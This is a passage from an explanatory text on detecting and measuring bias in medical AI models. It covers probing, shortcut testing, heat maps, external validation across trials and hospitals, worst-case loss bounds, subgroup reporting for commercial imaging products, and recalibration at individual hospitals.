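A model encodes information if someone can recover it from the model's internal state, and uses it if changing that information changes the prediction. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argue that a successful probe shows only that the information is encoded. To illustrate the difference, suppose a small network reduces each X-ray to two numbers, and its last layer adds them to get a disease score.

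| Patient | First number | Second number | Disease score (sum) | Sex probe (first minus second) | Disease score with weights 1.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy woman | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Ill woman | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Healthy man | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Ill man | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The probe identifies sex correctly every time, but the network doesn't use sex, because women and men in the same health get the same disease score. If the last layer instead multiplied the first number by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, the healthy man would get the same score as the ill woman. The probe's result would be identical for both networks, because a probe replaces the last layer, the only part that differs. Glocker's group compare probing to a diagnostic test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

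The group also tested whether unequal error rates come from the model or from the mix of patients in the test images. In the Californian X-rays, a network wrongly labelled 23% of Black patients with an abnormal X-ray as "no finding", compared with 20% of patients overall. When the researchers resampled the test images so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same disease rates, the figure for Black patients fell to 20%. In the Boston data, it fell from 25% to 21%. Much of this gap therefore reflected differences between the patients in the test images.

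Resampling barely helped for fluid around the lungs. The network detected it in 71% of affected Black patients and 77% of affected White patients before resampling, and in 72% and 78% afterwards. Like reweighting, resampling can't correct for unrecorded characteristics or labels that are wrong more often in one group, so the remaining gap between the groups could have several causes.

### Changing how strongly a model encodes age

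Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, went a step further by changing the encoding itself. They gave a network one output for the disease and another for the patient's age, both fed by the same shared layers. Training adjusts the shared layers according to

gradient of the disease loss + λ × gradient of the age loss.

A positive λ makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one removes information about age. The researchers trained five networks for each of 25 values of λ, then measured how well a probe could recover age from each network, how accurately the network detected the disease, and how much its error rates varied with age. If networks that encode more age are also less fair, the encoding is probably contributing to the unfairness.

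The main test was detecting fluid around the lungs in the NIH's X-rays. The researchers also dropped some patients to make two other versions of the data, one with a larger age difference between people with and without the condition and one with no age difference. In the table, a positive correlation means that networks that encoded more information about age tended to have more unequal error rates.

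| Condition and data | Average age difference | Correlation of age encoding with unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Fluid around the lungs, larger difference | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Fluid around the lungs, balanced data | Removed | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Acne, skin images | 18.6 years | 0.18 (not significant) |

Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with a probe error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on balanced data differed in performance by an average of 1.6% per decade of the patient's age, and those trained on the data with the larger difference by 47%. Probe error could not have distinguished these two sets of networks.

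For acne, the networks encoded age strongly and their performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age, but changing the encoding had no clear effect on that difference. Brown and colleagues conclude that something other than a shortcut caused the unfairness. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the correlation between encoding and unfairness, 0.18 (p = 0.07), is close to the 0.22 (p = 0.02) that they count as a shortcut in the original X-ray data. The test is more convincing when the effect is large. For enlarged hearts and race, the correlation was 0.47, and some networks were fairer than the original and no less accurate.

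Shortcut testing requires training many networks, so a hospital that buys a finished product can't do it. The test also defines a shortcut by whether it affects the gap in errors between groups, so it would not flag a network that relied on age in a way that harmed older and younger patients equally.

### What heat maps can and cannot show

Heat maps, such as the saliency maps described earlier, need only one trained model and one image. They helped expose the left-right markers in the COVID-19 X-rays. Sourget's group used a related method, SHAP, to show that a network relied on pacemakers to predict an enlarged heart. Pacemakers are common in people with heart disease but don't cause an enlarged heart.

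Both examples involve a visible object in one place. A map can't pinpoint a shortcut spread over the whole image, such as the noise of a particular scanner. Sourget's maps sometimes marked the edges of an X-ray for no apparent reason. A map also can't show which property of a region matters. On the eye photographs, the maps highlighted the optic disc, which looks reassuring, but the network may have been using the disc's size. The SHAP results for Delphi-2M likewise could not distinguish a link between diseases from a gap in the records.

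Some maps depend little on the model. Cooke and colleagues cite studies in which the maps stayed nearly identical after researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers. Such a map may just trace the edges in the picture. The same check is easy to run on a new model, and a map that fails it should not count as evidence. Even with good maps, an expert needs to look through many of them, because a single image can't show whether a pattern is typical.

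### Matching the method to the bias

Most of these methods look for an unwanted clue in the data. They would not have revealed the deaths missing from UK Biobank or the anaemia that doctors never recorded, because a model trained on records that lack this information contains no information about the right answer.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| G-AUDIT | Recorded attributes that could become shortcuts | Inputs, labels and attributes, before training |
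| AEquity | A label or sample that suits one group less well | A small balanced sample with group membership |
| Hiding anatomy | Clues outside the relevant part of an image | Outlines of the anatomy and the model |
| Adding a finding (RoentMod) | Predictions that respond to the wrong disease | A tested image editor and the model's predictions |
| Probes and ShortKit-ML | Encoded site, sex, age or race | Internal states and recorded attributes |
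| Sparse autoencoder with edited records (*TRAIL-UKB*) | Recording patterns nobody had listed | Full access to the model and many records |
| Testing within strata, as with tumour grade | Reliance on a known feature that accompanies the label | Test data that record the feature |
| Resampled test set | Error gaps caused by the mix of patients | A large test set with patient characteristics |
| Shortcut testing | Encoding that drives unequal errors | Recorded attributes and the means to train many models |
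| Heat maps | Visible marks in one place | The model, images and an expert reviewer |
| Comparison with outside figures | Missing diagnoses, missing deaths and unusually healthy volunteers | National statistics, a census or tests of everyone |

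## Testing on other hospitals and populations

The methods in the previous section mostly look for a bias that someone already suspects. A developer can also test a finished model on new patients to see whether its performance holds up. How much this reveals depends on how the new patients and their records differ from the training data. Moons and colleagues use "apparent performance" for a score on the training data and "internal validation" for a score on held-out or resampled parts of the same dataset.

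### When the test set shares the bias

In the earlier example, 20% of each group has the disease, but doctors have recorded it in 18% of group A and 10% of group B. A model trained on the records predicts those rates, while a correct model would predict 20% for everyone.

| Scored against | Measure | Model trained on the records | Correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out records | Average loss (lower is better) | 0.398 | 0.417 |
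| Held-out records | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| The disease itself | Average loss | 0.523 | 0.500 |
| The disease itself | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The wrong model scores better on both measures in the held-out records because they contain the same gaps as the training records. Testing on more of these records would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

### From a random split to a silent trial

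The table lists several ways developers can make the test data differ from the training data. In the last, a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on current patients and stores the predictions without showing them to staff.

| Test data | What the test can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of the same data | Overfitting, meaning patterns that arose by chance in the training data | Every bias that the whole dataset shares |
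| Later patients at the same hospitals | Reliance on habits or equipment that have since changed | Stable local habits and shortcuts |
| Hospitals left out of training | Site signatures and local ordering habits | Habits common to all the hospitals, such as putting in chest drains |
| Another country | Reliance on one health system's records or mix of patients | Biases present in both countries, or outside the range of people tested |
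| Silent trial | Inputs that arrive too late, label leakage and changes since training | Wrong labels and the effects of acting on the predictions |

Passing one step doesn't make the others unnecessary. A test on old records from another country can't show whether the inputs would have been available in time, and a silent trial leaves open whether the model works elsewhere if it runs at the hospital that supplied the training data.

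A test in a new place can also miss a bias if the new data do not differ from the training data in the relevant respect. The Danish test of Delphi-2M included nobody under 50, so it could not reveal the missing deaths at younger ages. For tissue slides, site-preserving splits gave a more realistic estimate of performance than random splits, but they can still miss a shortcut that works at every site, such as relying on tumour grade.

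A poor result can also be hard to interpret. The new hospital may have sicker patients or label disease differently, or the model may have relied on a shortcut. If the new data are themselves biased, an accurate model can look inaccurate. This may have happened to heart disease calculators tested on UK Biobank data.

A silent trial is the best of these tests for finding leakage, such as the later diagnoses that developers had dated to the day of admission. A model running on live data has to predict before anyone has entered the diagnosis. However, patients in a silent trial still receive the usual care, so the pneumonia model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk would have passed.

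### Five trials of schizophrenia drugs

External validation is uncommon partly because comparable datasets are scarce. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, which ran at 194 sites. Each trial randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo, so doctors' choice of treatment could not distort the outcomes as it does in hospital records.

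The researchers used data from 1,513 patients with measurements at the start and after four weeks. They predicted whether a patient's symptoms would meet standard criteria for remission at four weeks. The 217 inputs included demographic details, psychiatric history, symptom scores, blood results and the assigned treatment. The model was an elastic net, a regression with penalties that shrink its weights and set some of them to zero. The researchers measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 0.5 is chance level.

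| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same patients as in training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Each of the other trials | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Overfitting accounts for two thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54, and ordinary cross-validation revealed it. The remaining third appeared only when the models were tested on patients from another trial. Training on four trials together did not help. The pattern was the same with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and with other definitions of improvement.

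Chekroud and colleagues suggest three explanations. The trials enrolled different kinds of patients, including teenagers, older adults and people in their first episode of illness, although the models also did poorly when tested across the most similar trials. The data may have lacked useful predictors, such as patients' social circumstances. Finally, outcomes may depend on details of each trial, such as its recruitment or treatment protocol. A model trained on data from a single trial or hospital can't learn the effect of something that is the same for every patient there.

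Some of the loss may have come from predicted probabilities that were too high or too low overall, rather than from ranking patients wrongly. Balanced accuracy depends on a cut-off, and the share of patients in remission ranged from 24% in the trial of older adults to 47% in the first-episode trial. The models also predicted schizophrenia outcomes poorly to begin with, since 0.60 is only modestly better than chance. Delphi-2M, which had more information to work with, lost only 0.02 of AUROC in Denmark. The schizophrenia trials are therefore good evidence that success within one dataset doesn't guarantee success in another, but they don't show that most medical models would do no better than chance on new data.

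Chekroud's group consider it a pragmatic option to test a model on later patients from the same population and use it only there. They warn that the model may fail in any other population.

### A worst case for people outside the data

Often a developer has no outcome data from the target population at all. Liu and colleagues propose a way to calculate how badly a model might do there. Their method needs three inputs:

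- the model and its biased dataset, including variables that might have influenced who got into it;
- individual-level data from the target population on at least one variable known to influence selection, such as age in a census;
- the average and variance, in the target population, of every other variable that might have influenced selection.

Call the known selection variables K and the others H. H is recorded in the biased dataset, but for the target population the developer knows only its averages and variances. With S = 1 again meaning that a person is in the biased data, the bound is

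expected loss in the target ≤ average over the biased data of (w × φ × loss),

w = P(K) / P(K | S = 1),

φ = maxₕ P(X, Y | K, H = *h*, S = 1) / P(X, Y | K, S = 1).

The factor w is ordinary reweighting on the known variables. The factor φ accounts for H by assuming the worst case. For each combination of inputs and outcome, it is calculated as if everyone had the value of H at which that combination is most common. The combination's true frequency in the target is an average over the values of H, and an average can't exceed the maximum, so the true loss can't exceed the bound.

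In the earlier example, well-off people had a 5% risk and poor people a 15% risk, and the model predicted 7% when the true average was 10%. Suppose income is H and there are no known variables to reweight. The model's average logarithmic loss is 0.254 in the cohort and 0.331 in the population. The bound uses the highest rate of disease in either income group (15%) and the highest rate of staying healthy (95%), which gives 0.468. Because those two rates add up to 110%, the bound is slightly higher than the loss could be in any real population, even one in which everybody was poor (0.461).

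The proof rests on three assumptions. First, among people with the same K and H, being in the data must be independent of their inputs and outcome. Second, every kind of person in the target population must have some chance of being in the data. Third, the loss can't be negative, which is true of the usual loss functions. The first assumption is the hardest to defend, since it fails if people with the disease stay away for an unrecorded reason.

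The developer also has to work out which variables belong in H, which Liu's group do by looking for weights that make the biased data match the target's known averages or variances, and keeping the variables that reliably affect those weights across 1,000 resamples of the data. The procedure recovered the true selection variables fairly well, with F2 scores (like F1, but with more emphasis on sensitivity) of 0.84 on synthetic data and 0.81 on data from All of Us.

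To test the bound, the researchers simulated selection from a synthetic population and from 255,612 All of Us participants, so that they knew the true loss in the target population.

| Data | Tests in which the bound held | Tests in which the best reweighting method did not underestimate the loss | Average excess of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 90% | 50% | 0.06 |
| All of Us | 97% | 82% | 0.06 |

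Reweighting tries to estimate the loss, and an unbiased estimate would be too low about half the time. Its average error was only about 0.01 in most of these tests, less than the amount by which the bound exceeded the loss. The bound is preferable when underestimating the loss is worse than overestimating it, as is usually the case before a model goes into use.

The researchers also kept only prediction tasks in which selection raised the loss by at least 0.03, so the results don't show how often the bound would raise a false alarm about a model that selection had barely harmed. False alarms could be common, given the average excess of 0.06.

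Liu's group then tested the bound on real selection bias, using MIMIC-IV, a dataset from one Boston hospital, as the biased data and All of Us as the target. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, they could measure the true loss in All of Us, and the bound was close to it and did better than the other methods. For death within eight hours, the true loss was unknown, but the bound implied that the model would do worse outside the hospital. Earlier research on single-hospital mortality models makes that plausible. All of Us participants are also volunteers, so these results may not hold for the American population as a whole.

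With small samples or very strong selection, some kinds of people in the target population may be missing from the data. The calculated bound can then fall below the true loss, making the model look safer than it is. The researchers provide diagnostics for this problem, including a measure of how unequal the weights are. In the All of Us tests, the weights were so unequal that the effective sample size was only about one twenty-sixth of the actual sample size. The method also works best with a small number of categorical variables, so it can't yet be used on images.

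Liu and colleagues cite Epic's sepsis model, developed at three health systems, as a failure that such a calculation might have prevented. The calculation could have shown differences between hospitals, but it would not have revealed the label leakage, which came from the timing of the data and not from which patients were included.

### What studies of commercial products report

Companies sell hundreds of AI products for reading medical images. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 545 studies that tested 252 of these products on patients whose data had not been used to develop them. Of these studies, 392 (72%) broke down their patients by sex, age group or race and ethnicity. Only 77 of the 545 (14%) also reported the product's performance in those groups, and these covered 52 products.

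Studies reported results by race and ethnicity least often, and only eight gave both the number of patients and the product's performance in each group. More recent studies were not significantly more likely to report results by group, and company funding made no clear difference either. For 135 of the products, the researchers found only one study.

An overall figure says little about a small group. If a group makes up a share *x* of the patients with the disease, its sensitivity could be as low as

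1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / *x*,

which is what happens if every missed case belongs to that group. Tests of the most studied product, Lunit Insight CXR, had an average sensitivity of 84%. Women made up 47% of patients, so sensitivity among them could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, the minimum is zero. These are arithmetical limits, and nothing suggests that the product comes near them, but the published overall figures can't rule them out.

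Reporting results by group helps only if the groups are large enough. In their supplement, Walston and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 140 tuberculosis patients of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 95% sensitivity. If one person in ten has tuberculosis, the study needs about 1,400 people of each sex. Of 21 tuberculosis datasets, 14 were probably too small.

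*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined 20 products approved in Japan and found no results by age, sex or ethnicity, and no results for individual hospitals in the package inserts. Three products did report differences between scanner manufacturers. One system for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 59% of AI eye studies in highly cited journals reported patients' sex or gender and 36% reported their race, ethnicity or ancestry.

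American and European regulators don't require companies to publish the tests they submit, so companies may have better evidence than they publish. Unpublished evidence does little to help hospitals choose a product.

### What developers should disclose

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what a study of a prediction model should report. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out 27 main items, many of which correspond to routes by which bias enters a model. They ask developers to describe:

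- where the data came from, whom they represent and who was eligible;
- which treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them;
- how doctors or researchers established the outcome, and whether they did so in the same way across social groups;
- how much data was missing and what the developers did about it;
- how the test data differ from the training data;
- how well the model performs in key groups, with confidence intervals, and any variation between hospitals that they examined.

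The checklist covers reporting, not quality, so a study can meet every item and still describe a badly biased model. PROBAST+AI, a tool from Moons's group for judging quality, has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how they tested it, covering participants and data sources, inputs, outcome and analysis. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that applied the tool, it covers, among other things, whether the inputs would be available when a doctor uses the model and whether data leaked between training and testing.

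Under the STANDING Together recommendations, published in 2025, dataset creators should document a dataset's limitations, including which groups are missing, and users should check how those limitations affect different groups. Walston's group draw on them to advise researchers to report demographic data even when they expect no difference between groups, because a model may have learned a difference that nobody anticipated.

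Disclosure works best for biases that developers can see. UK Biobank's participation rates are public, so anyone who trains a model on its data can report them. But a developer who has only diagnosis codes can't report how many cases of anaemia the doctors missed.

### Testing and recalibrating at each hospital

A hospital can test a model on its own patients before using it. This avoids much of the uncertainty about selection, because these patients are the target population. Hospitals differ enough to justify the effort, as the widely varying cut-off scores for Epic's sepsis model showed.

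If the model ranks local patients well but its risks are too high or too low, the hospital can recalibrate it:

log-odds (new) = *a* + *b* × log-odds (old).

The hospital estimates *a* and *b* from its own patients. Changing *a* shifts every prediction up or down, and changing *b* makes the predictions more or less extreme. If *b* is positive, the ranking of patients stays the same, so recalibration can't fix a model that relies on a shortcut and ranks the wrong patients highest.

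Testing a model at another hospital can take years. To reach the suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event the model predicts, a hospital where 5% of patients have it needs 4,000 patients. That takes four years at 1,000 a year, and treatment may have changed by then. A model of ten-year risk takes ten years to test on new patients, unless the hospital has old records with the same inputs. Walston and colleagues note that individual hospitals may not have the resources to publish such tests, and suggest partnerships or shared networks of testing laboratories.

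Local testing also depends on the accuracy of local labels. Suppose a hospital buys the correct model from the start of this section, which predicts 20% for everyone in groups A and B. Its doctors miss cases at the same rates as in that example, so the recorded rate averages 14%. The model therefore appears to overestimate risk, and recalibration lowers every prediction to 14%. If doctors offer treatment at a predicted risk of 15% or more, nobody now qualifies. Recalibrating separately for each group, which may look fairer, gives 18% for group A and 10% for group B, so only group A qualifies. Recalibration has then added the hospital's pattern of missed diagnoses to a model that didn't have it.

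Whether to recalibrate a model therefore depends on the outcome it predicts. Hospitals record deaths on their own wards almost completely, so recalibrating a model of hospital deaths is reasonable, provided the hospital understands that the model predicts deaths under its current care. The hospital should recalibrate during a silent trial, before the model's predictions start to change who gets treated.

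For a disease that doctors often miss, a hospital needs a check that doesn't depend on its doctors' habits, such as UK Biobank's blood tests for anaemia. The check can be much smaller than a full validation if it only has to show whether the overall rate is right. If the true rate is 20%, testing 400 randomly chosen patients would estimate it to within about four percentage points, enough to show that the 14% in the records is too low. Comparing groups A and B would take about 400 patients from each.
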